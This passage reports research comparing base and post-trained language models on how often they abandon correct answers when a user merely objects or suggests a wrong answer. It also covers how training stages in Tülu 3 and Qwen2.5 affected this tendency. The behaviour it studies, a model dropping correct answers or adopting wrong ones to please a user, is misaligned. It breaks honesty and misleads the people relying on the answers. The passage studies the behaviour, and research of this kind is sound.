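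Backing down in conversation had a different origin. Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by certainty, then had the user object, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models they could test gave up at most 20% of answers in almost every group. The released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. When the user suggested a wrong answer instead, post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time.

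Yang and colleagues found that base models often abandoned correct answers, which seems to conflict with this, but their challenges escalated to arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues simply objected, which is closer to an annoyed passenger's complaint, and the base models mostly kept their answers.

If models had simply learned the manners of customer service in pretraining, their base versions should have given in more readily. They may have learned those manners but not applied them, because the test consisted of exam questions and didn't resemble a service conversation. Even so, post-training clearly strengthened the habit of giving in. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was strongest after training on example answers, and preference training then reduced it. When the user named an alternative, the released version of Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its most certain answers,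 fewer than its base version did. Training a model as an assistant therefore doesn't have to make it treat the customer as always right.
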